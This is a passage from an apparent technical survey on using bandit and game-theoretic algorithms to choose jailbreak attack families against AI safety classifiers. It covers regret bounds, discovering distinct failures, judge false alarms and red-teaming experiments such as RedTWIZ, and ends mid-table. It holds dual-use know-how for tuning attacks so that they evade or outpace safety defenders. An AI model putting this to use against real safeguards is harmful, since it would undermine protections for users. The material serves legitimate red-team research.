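| | Setting M | Setting S |
|---|---|---|
| Severe family | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Mild family | 0 | 1/3 |

The equilibrium is the severe family against setting S, with value 1/2. The attacker loses 1/6 by switching to the mild family, and the defender loses 1/6 by switching to setting M, so the self-play bound is (6 + 6) log *T*, ignoring constants.

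In games like this, the latest strategies converge, not just the averages, at a rate of about 1/√*t* with a constant that depends on the gaps. This does not conflict with the slower limit of *t* to the power −1/4 for uninformed players, which came from a game with a mixed equilibrium. A developer could also find the equilibrium from the record of play. After enough rounds, the attack family and the setting that the two sides chose most often are the equilibrium pair with probability at least 3/4, and repeating the run raises that probability.

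If the equilibrium is mixed, a √*T* term returns, but it depends on the number of actions the equilibrium uses rather than the total number available. With *a* families and *b* settings in use, the term is √(*T*(*a* + *b* − 2)). If a game has 30 families and four settings but its equilibrium uses only two of each, the term is √(2*T*), about a quarter of √(30*T*). The remaining actions add only a logarithmic term.

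A second bound in the same paper is smaller when the equilibrium puts nearly all its probability on one action. The researchers tested it on a two-by-two game that was more lopsided for longer runs, with 512 runs of each length. The theory predicts regret of about *T*^(1/3) for Tsallis-INF, and allows up to √*T* for Exp3 and up to *T* for ordinary UCB, which ignores the opponent. The measured growth agreed with these predictions.

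### Bounds against an arbitrary defender

A defender with its own aims might not run Tsallis-INF. In *Adversarial Learning in Games with Bandit Feedback*, Ito and colleagues studied what an attacker can guarantee against any defender. They compared Tsallis-INF, which chooses at random and uses only its own scores, with Maximin-UCB, which observes the defender's setting and always plays the attack family with the highest optimistic estimate of its guaranteed score. They measured pure-strategy maximin regret, which is how far the attacker's score falls short of the best score a fixed attack can guarantee. This equals Nash regret whenever a pure equilibrium exists.

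Maximin-UCB's bound uses a third kind of gap, the amount by which an action pair's average score falls below the guaranteed value *v*. Pairs that score above *v* add no regret. If every upper bound is valid, the chosen family's optimistic guarantee is at least *v*, so the upper bound of the pair played is also at least *v*. A pair with gap Δ can meet this condition only while its bonus is comparable to Δ, so it is played at most about (log *T*)/Δ² times and adds Δ to the regret each time.

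| Method and opponent | Bound when a strict pure equilibrium exists, ignoring constants | In the variant above |
|---|---|---|
| Tsallis-INF in self-play | (sum of 1/row gap + sum of 1/column gap) × log *T* | 12 log *T* |
| Tsallis-INF against any defender | (sum of 1/row gap) × (1/smallest column gap) × log *T* | 36 log *T* |
| Maximin-UCB against any defender | (sum of 1/pair gap) × log *T* | 8 log *T* |

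An equilibrium is strict if either side would do strictly worse by switching to any other action.

The constants hidden in these bounds matter for a red team. With the constants in its proof, Tsallis-INF's gap-dependent bound does not fall below its worst-case bound in this game until about 50 million rounds, although no attempt was made to keep them small. Maximin-UCB's constants are more useful, but its proof repeats the error found earlier in the UCB proof, which overlooks that the measured average can itself be too high. Correcting this error multiplies the bound on the number of appearances by four. Over 12,000 attacks, Maximin-UCB's corrected bound on total shortfall is about 450, compared with 621 for Tsallis-INF. Over 120,000 attacks, the bounds are about 560 and 1,960.

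Both bounds also grow with the number of attacks, so they would be too large to be useful with thousands of variants. The Tsallis-INF bound has a term for each attack family, and the Maximin-UCB bound has one for each pair that scores below *v*. The paper extends the two methods to games in which an average score depends linearly on a few features of the attack and the setting. The bound for the informed version then depends on the number of features rather than the number of attacks. The bound for the uninformed version still has a fixed term, which is larger when there are more attacks.

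### Two games in which the ranking reverses

Ito and colleagues give a pair of two-by-two games. Each method has the better bound in one of them, by a factor of 1/*ε*, where *ε* is a small positive number. The tables below show the payoffs rescaled to harm scores. In both games, the equilibrium is family A against setting 1, with value 1/2.

Maximin-UCB has the better bound in this one:

| | Setting 1 | Setting 2 |
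|---|---|---|
| Family A | 1/2 | 1/2 + *ε* |
| Family B | 0 | 1 |

The only pair that scores below 1/2 is family B against setting 1, and its gap is large, so Maximin-UCB's regret is on the order of log *T*. For Tsallis-INF, the row gap is 1/2 and the column gap is *ε*, which gives (log *T*)/*ε*. (The paper prints these two labels the other way round, but the bound multiplies the gaps, so it is unaffected.)

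The small column gap lets the defender disguise a bad attack with little loss. Suppose *ε* is 0.05 and the defender uses setting 2 in 45% of rounds. Family B then scores 0.45 on average and family A about 0.52. An uninformed attacker needs several hundred trials of each to be confident which is better. If it uses both equally in the meantime, it averages 0.486, less than the 0.5 that family A alone would guarantee. An attacker that sees the settings can sort the scores by column and easily notice that family B always fails against setting 1.

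No uninformed method can avoid this problem in general. For small gaps, the paper proves that every uninformed learner has some game and some defender for which its regret is at least on the order of 1/(row gap × column gap), or √*T* if that is smaller. Self-play has lower regret, with the sum of the two inverse gaps in place of their product, because a defender that is also trying to reduce harm has no reason to keep up the disguise.

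If the gaps are zero, a loss on the order of √*T* is unavoidable. Suppose two attacks each succeed half the time, except that one always fails against a setting the defender uses in 1% of rounds. That attack succeeds 49.5% of the time overall. Over 10,000 rounds, an attacker who sees only scores cannot reliably distinguish 49.5% from 50%. If the attacker uses both attacks equally, it loses about 25 successes, which is a quarter of √*T*. An attacker who also sees the setting can notice the pattern after only a few of those rare rounds.

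In the other game, Tsallis-INF has the better bound:

| | Setting 1 | Setting 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Family A | 1/2 | 1 |
| Family B | 0 | 1/2 − *ε* |

Family B is worse against both settings. The row and column gaps are both 1/2, so Tsallis-INF's regret is on the order of log *T*. Maximin-UCB's bound, however, is (log *T*)/*ε*, because family B against setting 2 scores only *ε* below the guaranteed value.

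A defender who can predict the attacker's next move can slow Maximin-UCB down in this way. The defender answers family A with setting 1 and family B with setting 2. The attacker soon learns that family A scores 1/2 against setting 1. Family B never faces setting 1, where it would fail, so that entry keeps its optimistic starting value. Family B therefore still looks competitive until the attacker has estimated its score against setting 2 accurately, which takes about (log *T*)/*ε*² trials. If the attacker chose at random, the defender could not match its settings to the attacks so reliably, and the attacker would soon discover family B's weakness.

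Maximin-UCB therefore does better in one game because of the information it observes, and worse in the other partly because its moves are predictable. The paper leaves open whether an informed method can achieve both bounds at once.

### The price of full determinism

In the original severe-and-mild game, a fixed attack guarantees the attacker nothing, while the equilibrium mix guarantees 2/9. If Maximin-UCB breaks ties by a fixed rule, a defender who knows the algorithm and the history can predict and block every move, keeping total harm at zero over 12,000 rounds. The attacker's pure-strategy maximin regret is also zero, so the theorem holds but gives no useful guarantee here.

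Against the same defender, Tsallis-INF's external regret bound guarantees far more harm, an expected total of at least 2,046. The best single family in hindsight would have caused at least 2/9 per round, or 2,667 in total, and Tsallis-INF falls short of that by at most 621 on average. UCB for matrix games would also be harder to block, because it draws its move from a mixed strategy.

In any game without a pure equilibrium, the same reasoning shows that with Tsallis-INF, the attacker's shortfall against the best fixed guarantee has a bound that does not grow with *T*. External regret grows at most as √*T*, while the advantage of the mixed value over the best fixed guarantee accumulates in proportion to *T* and eventually exceeds the regret. If that advantage is *d* per round, the shortfall never exceeds about 4*K*/*d*. The argument works for any algorithm whose external regret is at most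 of order √(*KT*).

### Easy games in which standard methods stay slow

Pure-strategy maximin regret is an easy target to meet when the equilibrium is mixed. Maiti and colleagues proved that the standard methods are slow when measured by Nash regret, even in two-by-two games with no small gaps.

One of their results concerns Hedge and similar rules, which look only at how well each attack scored and ignore which setting produced the scores. The example is:

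| | Setting 1 | Setting 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Family A | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Family B | 0 | 1 |

If the defender uses each setting half the time, both families average 1/2, so a rule of this kind ends up using them about equally. The equilibrium mix is 2/3 to 1/3, which can be worked out only from the structure of the matrix. If the defender tilts very slightly towards setting 1, the 50:50 attacker falls short of the game's value, while the equilibrium attacker loses nothing. When the tilt is on the order of 1/√*T*, the attacker cannot detect it within the run, and the losses add up to the order of √*T*. The guaranteed loss is only √*T*/400, or 25 points in 100 million rounds, so the result shows how regret grows but gives little indication of its size in a short test.

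UCB for matrix games instead fails because it tends to underuse the severe family in the severe-and-mild game. In the proof, the defender plays close to its equilibrium for half the run and then switches to the most damaging reply. UCB corrects its mistake, but its probabilities move by only about *T*^(−3/2) per round, so it keeps losing for a constant fraction of the run.

Maiti and colleagues designed an algorithm that corrects itself faster, by about 1/*T* per round. It first estimates the matrix, then plays near the estimated equilibrium. After each round, it shifts a little probability towards the family that does better against the setting the defender just used. These shifts cancel errors in the estimates that the defender tries to exploit by favouring one setting, and if the defender favours a setting without such an error to exploit, the shifts earn the attacker more than the value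 of the game. In two-by-two games with a unique equilibrium, the method's Nash regret grows at most as (log *T*)².

The experiments used the severe-and-mild matrix, with runs of 10 to 100 million rounds and 128 trials. One defender played its equilibrium strategy for half the run and the most damaging reply afterwards. Another always played the most damaging reply, and a third switched between these two strategies in response to the attacker during the first half. Against all three defenders, the new algorithm had lower regret as the runs grew longer than UCB and Exp3, whose regret approached √*T* growth.

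The advantage may come too late for a red team. The bound has the form (log *T*)/Δ³ + (log *T*)²/Δ², where Δ is the smallest difference between two entries in the same row or column. Here Δ is 1/3, and with both constants set to 1, the bound exceeds √*T* until about 7 million rounds.

In September 2026, Zhang extended the (log *T*)² growth rate to every finite matrix, including games with several equilibria. Larger games are harder because the defender can show some settings far less often than others, so the attacker's estimates differ greatly in accuracy. Zhang's algorithm, Optimistic Payoff Balancing, makes larger adjustments where the estimates are less certain and relies on the most accurate columns first. But each pair keeps its optimistic starting score until it has come up many times. A red team with 12,000 attacks would spend nearly all of them in a stage planned for 65,536 rounds.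 With 30 families and four settings, a pair must come up 5,684 times at that stage before the algorithm uses its measured average, so at most two of the 120 pairs could reach the threshold. Even in a two-by-two game, the threshold is nearly 5,000.

### Testing every pair and discarding the losers

*Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback* (Yılmaz and Dimitrakakis, 2025) adapts two simpler methods, which use neither optimism nor sampling weights, to games in which one controller chooses both players' moves and the equilibrium is pure and unique. These assumptions fit a company testing its own classifier better than they fit an outside tester.

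Explore-then-commit tries every pair equally often and then plays the apparent equilibrium for the rest of the run. The right number of trials depends on the gap, which the tester does not know. For success-or-failure scores, a gap of 0.5 and 12,000 rounds, the paper's formula gives 106 trials per pair. A two-by-two game then needs 424 trials in total, but a game with 30 families and four settings needs about 12,700, which is more than the 12,000 rounds available.

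Adaptive elimination does not need to know the gap in advance. It starts by assuming a large gap, tries every pair, and drops those from which one side could clearly gain by switching. It then halves the assumed gap and tests the remaining pairs more thoroughly. Its regret bound is about log(*T*Δ²)/Δ per pair, but the proof assumes that when the algorithm compares a pair's score with those of other pairs, those others have had equally many trials. This is no longer true once the algorithm has dropped them.

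Hait and colleagues explain why this is an obstacle, using a three-by-three game in which one pair looks like an equilibrium although each side could gain *ε* by switching. The evidence for those gains lies in two other pairs, both so far from equilibrium that an elimination rule would drop them early. Judging a good pair in a game can therefore require repeated trials of bad ones, whereas in an ordinary bandit problem the player can judge an action by trying only that action.

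Yılmaz and Dimitrakakis compared their methods with Tsallis-INF in runs of 10,000 rounds, averaged over 100 random games with a pure equilibrium. Elimination finished with lower regret than Tsallis-INF. When the gaps were large, Tsallis-INF was ahead for the first 1,000 rounds, so the better choice depended on the number of rounds available. When the gaps were small, Tsallis-INF struggled to find the equilibrium. Elimination had the advantage of controlling both players and seeing both moves, which Tsallis-INF cannot do. Explore-then-commit did poorly, but the researchers had picked its number of trials per pair at random between 100 and 2,500. In a two-by-two game, 2,500 trials per pair use all 10,000 rounds, leaving none for the commit phase.

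### Seeing the setting or choosing at random

Most of these comparisons change two things at once, because the informed methods tend to be the ones with deterministic estimates. The lower bounds help separate the two effects.

| What the attacker sees after each round | Growth of Nash regret against any defender |
|---|---|
| Its own score | √*T* is unavoidable in some two-by-two games |
| A noisy score for every pair, but not the defender's setting | √*T* is unavoidable in some two-by-two games |
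| Its own score and the defender's setting | At most (log *T*)² in every finite game |

Maiti and colleagues proved the result in the middle row. Even if the attacker receives a fresh estimate of the entire matrix after every round, its regret still grows at least as fast as √*T*. The attacker cannot distinguish two matrices whose entries differ by about 1/√*T*, and a defender who always makes the most damaging reply can exploit this. The attacker needs to know which actions the defender is favouring, which more payoff data cannot reveal.

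UCB for matrix games observes the defender's setting and still has √*T* regret, so the attacker must also react to it quickly to do better. The two algorithms that achieve (log *T*)² regret compute a mixed strategy from the history and draw an attack from it, as UCB does. Neither adds noise to its estimates or tries uncertain attacks at random. The known improvement in Nash regret therefore comes from using the defender's moves, and randomness is needed only in the final draw.

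Random choice matters more when the attacker receives only its own scores, as ordinary UCB and Tsallis-INF do. A defender can predict ordinary UCB's next attack and so make UCB's regret grow in proportion to *T*. Tsallis-INF chooses at random, and its regret cannot grow faster than √*T*.

### What a red team can check

A company can record which setting is active during each attack with almost no extra work, but an outside tester who cannot see the setting is limited to methods such as Exp3 and Tsallis-INF.

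Once the settings are recorded, a pilot test can show whether the game is likely to have a pure equilibrium. The team finds the lowest average score for each attack family across the settings and keeps the highest of these. It then finds the highest average score for each setting across the families and keeps the lowest. If the two results are equal, the game has a pure equilibrium, and one fixed attack secures the full value. The results are 0 and 1/3 in the severe-and-mild game, so the attacker has to mix, while both are 1/2 in the variant with partial blocking. In a 30-by-4 game, testing each pair 25 times would take 3,000 attacks and estimate each success rate with a standard error of at most ten percentage points, which is precise enough to reveal large gaps but not to confirm equality.

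Ignoring constants, a run of *T* rounds cannot detect gaps much smaller than √((log *T*)/*T*), which is about three percentage points for 12,000 attacks. The factor of 1/*ε* between Tsallis-INF and Maximin-UCB stops growing once *ε* is that small, because the total loss from a pair with gap *ε* cannot exceed *εT*.

A company that runs Tsallis-INF on both sides can skip the pilot and track the share of rounds in which each side uses its most common action. Under a unique pure equilibrium, that share approaches 100% for both sides. If every equilibrium is mixed, at least one side keeps using several actions. An outside tester can see only its own share, and a high share may just mean that the defender never changes its setting.

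The timing of failures can show whether the defender is adapting. If an attack family's success rate drops soon after the attacker starts to favour it, and recovers when the attacker moves on, the defender is probably responding, and a predictable attacker risks being blocked every time. If success rates stay the same however the attacker behaves, the defender's setting is probably fixed or follows its own schedule, and being predictable is less risky for the attacker.

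## What counts as finding failures faster

Regret is based on total harm scores, but a red team wants to learn what is wrong with a model, so minimising regret can conflict with finding flaws. Suppose one attack family succeeds 30% of the time and always exposes the same flaw, while another succeeds 5% of the time and exposes a new flaw with each success. Over 1,000 attacks, the first yields about 300 successes and one flaw, and the second about 50 successes and 50 flaws. A low-regret attacker settles on the first family, because using only the second would add 250 points of regret.

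"Faster" can refer to at least four targets, which call for different methods:

| Target | When the search ends | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|
| First failure | At the first real success | Even coverage of the attack families |
| Distinct failures | When the budget runs out | Good-UCB |
| Every family above a harm threshold | When the tester has confirmed or ruled out each family | HDoC, a form of good-arm identification |
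| Equilibrium | When one pair of actions passes the test for a pure equilibrium | MidSearch |

The first three methods assume that the classifier does not react to the attacks, and the fourth assumes that the tester controls both sides. All four are better suited to a company testing its own system than to a contest with an independent defender.

### Waiting for the first failure

An attack that works once in 100 tries is easy to miss. The chance that 50 tries all fail is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, and a tester needs 299 tries for a 95% chance of at least one success. If only one of 30 attack families ever works, and only 1% of the time, a tester who divides tries evenly among the families needs about 9,000 tries for the same chance.

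Bandit algorithms can do little to shorten the wait for a first success when the judge records only success or failure, because every score until then is zero. Ordinary UCB picks the attack family with the fewest trials, so it cycles through the list. The gain version of Exp3 leaves its weights unchanged after a score of zero, so it keeps choosing uniformly at random. Thompson sampling lowers its estimate of a family after each failed attack, which steers it towards families it has tried less. All three therefore cover the list fairly evenly until an attack succeeds.

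Cycling through the families finds a working one sooner on average than random draws, which sometimes repeat a family before trying the others. If one family in 30 always succeeds, cycling finds it after 15.5 attacks on average and random draws find it after 30. If that family succeeds only 1% of the time, the advantage almost disappears, with averages of about 2,985 and 3,000. Algorithms can learn sooner if the judge gives partial credit for near misses.

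### How a low-regret attacker stops looking

The algorithms behave differently after the first success, and those with the lowest regret try the remaining families least. Suppose family A succeeds 30% of the time, and family B succeeds 1% of the time but exposes a different flaw. By a classic lower bound for long runs, a consistently low-regret algorithm must try family B at least about (ln *T*)/*D* times in *T* attacks, where *D* measures how easily scores distinguish a 1% success rate from a 30% one. Here *D* is 0.31, so the bound is about 30 tries in 12,000 attacks. Chapelle and Li found in *An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling* that Thompson sampling's regret grew at close to this minimum rate in ordinary bandit problems.

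Thirty tries miss family B's flaw with probability 0.74. Ignoring constants, Exp3 makes √*T*/Δ tries, or about 380 here, and misses the flaw only 2% of the time. An even split gives family B 6,000 tries and almost certainly finds the flaw, but it gives up about 1,740 successes, compared with about nine for the low-regret attacker. Exp3's extra exploration increases its regret but makes it more likely to find the flaw. A deterministic rule that reserved some attacks for every family would have the same benefit, because the benefit comes from the number of tries.

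A similar conflict arises when the tester must recommend one option at the end. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, contrast a trial of treatments for a severe disease with a trial of cosmetic creams. Every poor choice in the first trial harms a patient, so regret during the trial matters. In the second, only the quality of the cream that goes on sale matters. Automated red-teaming usually resembles the cream trial, because a failed attack only uses up resources.

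Simple regret, the measure of success here, is how far the final recommendation falls short of the best option. A better guarantee on regret during the test provably implies a worse limit on simple regret. If trials are split evenly among the options, simple regret can shrink exponentially with the number of trials, *T*. If an algorithm guarantees regret of order log *T*, its simple regret can shrink only as a power of *T* in some problems, because it may get a few unlucky scores from the best option and then return to it too rarely to correct the mistake. This result concerns long runs. With small or moderate budgets, low-regret algorithms can make better recommendations than an even split, which spends many trials on options that are clearly poor.

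### Counting distinct failures with Good-UCB

*Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice* (Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier, 2012) presents an algorithm for finding as many different failures as possible. The problem came from electricity grids, where operators may have only minutes to find dangerous faults among more than 100,000 possible ones. Several programs suggest faults to simulate, and the operator must decide which program to use next. In red-teaming, each attack family corresponds to one of these programs.

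Good-UCB estimates the chance that the next attack from a family will expose a flaw nobody has seen. It uses the Good-Turing estimate, which is the number of flaws seen exactly once divided by the number of attacks. A flaw seen only once would have been new if its attack had come last, so the share of such attacks estimates the chance that the next one will expose a new flaw. On average the estimate is too high by at most 1/*n* after *n* attacks.

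The algorithm works as follows.

1. Use each attack family once.
2. For each family, count the flaws that it has exposed exactly once and that no other family has exposed. Divide by *n*, the number of attacks from that family.
3. Add a bonus of *C*√(ln(4*t*)/*n*), where *t* is the current round and *C* is a constant.
4. Use the family with the highest total, record any flaw, and return to step 2.

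Suppose the attacker has used two families 100 times each. Family A has succeeded 40 times but exposed only four flaws, each more than once. Family B has succeeded six times and exposed five flaws, four of them only once. Ordinary UCB would favour family A because of its higher success rate. Good-UCB estimates the chance of a new flaw as 0 for family A and 0.04 for family B. With *C* = 0.5, both families get an exploration bonus of 0.13, so Good-UCB chooses family B. If family B's estimate stayed at 0.04, the attacker would use it about 100 more times before trying family A again.

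Regret, the shortfall against an ideal strategy, is a poor measure for this problem because a flaw that the attacker misses now can still be found later. Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier call this the "restoring property" of the game. Any reasonable method eventually finds every flaw, so its regret shrinks to zero. Yet their conventional bound on regret grows roughly as √*t*, and for 30 families and 12,000 attacks it exceeds 31,000 flaws. They therefore also prove bounds on how long Good-UCB takes to leave only a given share of flaws undiscovered.

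Their main example has seven sources. Failures make up 51.2% of the possible outcomes from the first source, and each later source has half the share of the one before. With 1,000 equally likely outcomes per source, there are 1,016 failures in all. According to their large-scale formulas, an ideal strategy that always attacks the source with the most undiscovered failures finds 512 failures in about 2,080 attacks. Splitting the same number of attacks evenly across the sources finds about 261. The even split comes closer to the ideal strategy when the sources are more alike, and matches it when they all contain the same number of failures.

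Good-UCB approaches the ideal strategy as the number of outcomes grows. In simulations with 128 to 10,000 outcomes per source, it found failures much faster than sampling the sources evenly, although it trailed the ideal strategy in the smaller problems. Good-UCB is a form of deterministic optimism, so these results show that optimism can speed up discovery when it is applied to the right quantity. The simulations did not include Exp3 or Thompson sampling.

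The theory behind Good-UCB assumes that no two sources can expose the same failure. Attack families may well overlap, and if they do, even choosing the family most likely to expose a new failure on the next attempt is not always optimal. Good-UCB still beat an even split in a test with overlapping sources. A red team also needs a rule for deciding when two successes expose the same failure. If it counts every success as new, the Good-Turing estimate becomes the success rate, and Good-UCB loses its advantage over ordinary UCB.

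### Finding every family above a threshold

Developers may want a list of every attack family whose success rate exceeds a tolerable threshold. In *Good Arm Identification via Bandit Feedback*, Kano, Honda and colleagues (2017) introduced HDoC, an algorithm that reports each such family as soon as it has enough evidence. HDoC uses an upper confidence bound to choose which family to test next, and confirms a family only when its lower confidence bound reaches the threshold. It drops a family once a cautious upper bound falls below the threshold.

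With *K* families and an allowed error probability of *δ*, the lower bound after *n* trials of a family is its measured success rate minus √(ln(4*Kn*²/*δ*)/(2*n*)). For 30 families and a 5% chance of error, HDoC needs 94 trials to confirm that a family with a measured rate of 50% exceeds a threshold of 20%. Confirming that a rare failure with a measured rate of 2% exceeds a 1% threshold takes about 159,000 trials, because the formula allows for as much noise in rare events as in common ones. A bound suited to rare events would reduce this to about 6,500. *lil'HDoC* (Tsai, Tsai and Lin, 2024) reduced the number of trials needed when success rates are close to the threshold.

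HDoC can report the good families without first proving that the others are bad. When the allowed error is small, most of its trials therefore go to the families it reports. In simulations, it outperformed two methods adapted from related problems. All three methods are deterministic, so the comparison does not test randomised exploration.

### Identifying the equilibrium

A company that can test any attack family against any classifier setting may want to identify the equilibrium pair, because it shows which setting to deploy. Maiti, Boczar and colleagues (2023), in *Near-Optimal Pure Exploration in Matrix Games*, studied this problem for games with a pure equilibrium. The number of trials needed depends mainly on the entries in the equilibrium's row and column. In a 30-by-4 game where the other entries in that row and column each differ from the equilibrium entry by 0.1, finding the equilibrium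 takes about 3,200 trials, compared with 12,000 for testing every entry to the same precision (ignoring constants and logarithmic factors).

The MidSearch algorithm repeatedly discards half of the rows (attack families) or half of the columns (classifier settings). To discard families, it estimates each setting's typical score from a random sample of entries in its column. It then tests every remaining family against the setting with the lowest typical score and drops the half that do worst. The equilibrium family survives because it scores relatively well against every setting.

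In a difficult 32-by-32 game with 170,000 trials, self-play with Exp3-IX identified the equilibrium in 282 of 300 runs. An earlier method using confidence bounds succeeded in 121 runs, and splitting the trials evenly succeeded in 99. Low-regret play can therefore find an equilibrium much more reliably than even coverage, because it concentrates trials on the actions that matter. In games with 1,024 actions per player, MidSearch remained almost perfect, while Tsallis-INF did worse as the smallest gap shrank from 0.1 to 0.0125. These results do not cover games with a mixed equilibrium, such as the severe-and-mild example.

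### Sending many attacks at once

Running attacks in parallel shortens a test, but the attacker must choose the whole batch before any of its scores return. Ordinary UCB's top choice does not change until new scores arrive, so in a batch of 100 it sends 100 attacks from the same family. Thompson sampling makes a new random draw for each attack, so the batch covers several families that might be the best. Exp3 also spreads its attacks, according to its weights.

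Repeating attacks from the same family is useful if the family can expose failures but rarely does. At a 1% success rate, 100 independent attacks have a 63% chance of finding at least one failure. Repetition is wasteful if the family never works or keeps exposing the same flaw.

Chapelle and Li measured the effect of delay in a simulated news-recommendation problem with ten items and a million steps. Each step had a one-in-1,000 chance of replacing an item with a new one. The table shows regret averaged over 100 runs.

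| Steps between updates | UCB | Thompson sampling | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24,145 | 9,105 | 2.65 |
| 32 | 28,148 | 9,451 | 2.98 |
| 100 | 37,141 | 11,550 | 3.22 |
| 1,000 | 226,220 | 59,256 | 3.82 |

The longest delay multiplied UCB's regret by 9.4 and Thompson sampling's by 6.5. Random choice reduced the damage from delay but did not prevent it. Thompson sampling was well ahead even with no delay, so most of its final lead must have a cause other than delay.

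Later evidence is mixed. *Tree Ensembles for Contextual Bandits* (2024) tested UCB and Thompson sampling with models built from decision trees and found no clear difference in how well they handled delay. *Asymptotic Performance of Thompson Sampling in the Batched Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kalkanlı and Özgür, 2021) proved that unmodified Thompson sampling keeps its long-run performance if the batches grow more slowly than exponentially. *Delay-Adaptive Learning in Generalized Linear Contextual Bandits* (Blanchet, Xu and Zhou, 2020) showed how to make both UCB and Thompson sampling robust to delay in another class of bandit problems. According to *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (2013), delay adds a fixed penalty to regret when average payoffs are stable but multiplies regret when an adversary controls the payoffs. Large batches therefore harm a red team more when the defender adapts.

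Deterministic methods can also spread a batch across different actions. Desautels, Krause and Burdick (2012), in *Parallelizing Exploration–Exploitation Tradeoffs with Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, developed GP-BUCB, an algorithm for problems where similar actions have similar payoffs. As *Near-linear Time Gaussian Process Optimization with Adaptive Batching and Resparsification* (2020) explains, GP-BUCB treats each pending trial as if it had already returned its predicted score. This leaves the estimate unchanged but lowers the uncertainty, so another action eventually becomes the top choice.

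In a simplified example, two attack families have had 25 trials each, with success rates of 30% and 25%, and the bonus after *n* trials is 1/√*n*. Ordinary UCB would give the first family all 100 attacks in the next batch. If pending attacks count as trials, the first family gets 79 and the second gets 21. Desautels and colleagues proved that batching raises GP-BUCB's regret by only a constant factor, whatever the batch size. *Parallel Gaussian Process Optimization with Upper Confidence Bound and Pure Exploration* (Contal, Buffoni and colleagues, 2013) instead combines choices based on upper confidence bounds with purely exploratory ones in the same batch.

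UCB for matrix games needs no such remedy to spread its attacks when the solution of its optimistic table is a mixed strategy, but the spread may be narrow. A linear-program solver typically returns a strategy that uses no more attack families than there are classifier settings, so with four settings a batch of 100 attacks would use at most four of the 30 families. If the solution is a single family, as in round 3 of the earlier severe-and-mild example, every attack in the batch comes from that family. Thompson sampling can cover more families by sampling a new matrix for every attack.

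### When the judge is wrong

Every measure of discovery depends on the judge. Random errors in the judge's scores cancel out in a family's average, but a discovery count includes only the highest scores, so the judge's false alarms accumulate in it.

Suppose 1% of attacks cause a real failure. The judge detects 90% of these (its recall) and wrongly flags 5% of harmless outputs. Out of 10,000 attacks:

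- 100 cause real failures, and the judge flags 90 of them;
- 9,900 are harmless, and the judge flags 495 of them;
- the judge flags 585 outputs in total, of which 90, or about 15%, are real failures.

A tester sending 50 attacks would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one flag, but only a 39% chance of causing at least one real failure. An algorithm could therefore appear to find its first failure sooner just by triggering a false alarm sooner.

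Learning can make the problem worse. Suppose one family never causes a real failure, but its style makes the judge flag 10% of its outputs. Another family causes real failures 3% of the time, and the judge flags about 7.6% of its outputs. A low-regret attacker will gradually settle on the harmless family because it is flagged more often. Good-UCB has the same weakness, because it counts varied false alarms as new flaws.

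Recent measurements suggest that real judges can be less accurate than the one in this example. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared automated judges with human majority votes on 596 model outputs. A dedicated classifier had a recall of 97.4%, and 83.5% of its flags were correct. Three general language models used as judges had recall between 6% and 65%, and 81% to 94% of their flags were correct. If a real failure occurs in 1% of attacks, a tester using a judge with 6% recall would need about 5,000 attacks, instead of 299, for a 95% chance that the judge flags one.

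The classifier's 83.5% would not hold in a test where failures are rare. If half of the 596 outputs were harmful, its false-alarm rate would have been about 19%. At that rate, if 1% of attacks succeeded, only about 5% of its flags would be correct.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 outputs that an automated judge had flagged. People rated 1,437 of them, or 22%, as harmful. (The paper gives these counts but swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless outputs.) On samples balanced between harmful and harmless outputs, four other judges performed only slightly better than chance on average. Since the study included only outputs that one judge had flagged, it shows how judges perform on suspicious cases, the ones a red team needs to sort, rather than on all outputs.

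The study also found that sampling many responses can inflate an attack's reported success, because each response is another chance for a false alarm. In one comparison, the attack that relied on repeated sampling had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest once the researchers corrected for false alarms.

### What repeated scoring can mend

Scoring the same output again helps only if the judge's errors change from one scoring to the next. In the example with 1% real failures, suppose a second scoring has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first. About 77% of outputs flagged twice are then real failures, up from 15% of those flagged once, and a third independent flag raises the share to 98%. If the judge repeats every mistake, the share stays at 15% however often it scores the output. If half of the false alarms recur every time and the rest are random, two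 flags raise the share only to about 24%.

Some judge errors are systematic. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that changing the style of a model's outputs could raise the share of harmful outputs that a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points on the same dataset. This could distort self-play. If a classifier setting sends some requests to a model with a different style, the defender may learn to favour that setting because the judge misses more of that model's harmful outputs.

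Adding more judges does not necessarily solve the problem. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found some types of request on which the judges almost always agreed but were consistently wrong. Three judges' accuracy fell from 51–59% to 17–30% on outputs that all the other judges had misjudged. Averaged scores from several judges did not clearly match human ratings either.

The study recommends collecting several flagged outputs for each harmful request instead of stopping at the first. If 15% of flags are real and the errors are independent, 18 flagged outputs have a 95% chance of including at least one real failure. A person still has to read them to find out which are real. If the attack never causes real harm, collecting more flags only adds to the reading.

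A red team can also use human labels to correct its estimated failure rate. It subtracts the false-alarm rate from the share of outputs flagged, then divides the result by recall minus the false-alarm rate. In the example this is (0.0585 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), which gives the correct rate of 1%. When failures are rare, a small error in the false-alarm rate changes the estimate a lot. If the team believed the false-alarm rate was 4%, it would estimate a failure rate of about 2.2%, and at 5.5% it would estimate 0.4%. Because false-alarm rates can differ between attack families, the team needs a sample of human labels from each family before it can compare their failure rates.

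## Bandit rules measured in red-teaming and software testing

Several teams have used bandit algorithms to choose attacks when testing real language models, and software testers use the same algorithms to decide where to look for bugs. These studies show how the bandit rules perform on realistic budgets. Nearly all use a target that does not react to the attacker, so they test the one-sided version of the red-teaming game.

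### Seven attack families and 200 scored attacks

*RedTWIZ* tests four rules for choosing among seven attack families. Each family uses multi-turn conversations to try to obtain malicious code or instructions. The target models were Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 and Amazon Nova Pro. Each run began with 200 attacks spread evenly over the families to gather data. The rule being tested then chose the family for each of another 200 attacks, and automated judges determined which of those succeeded.

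Round-robin, the baseline, cycled through the list of families. Epsilon-greedy, a simple form of randomised exploration, picked a family at random 30% of the time and otherwise used the one with the best record. The other two rules were ordinary UCB and Thompson sampling.

| Rule | Llama 3.1 8B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | Nova Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
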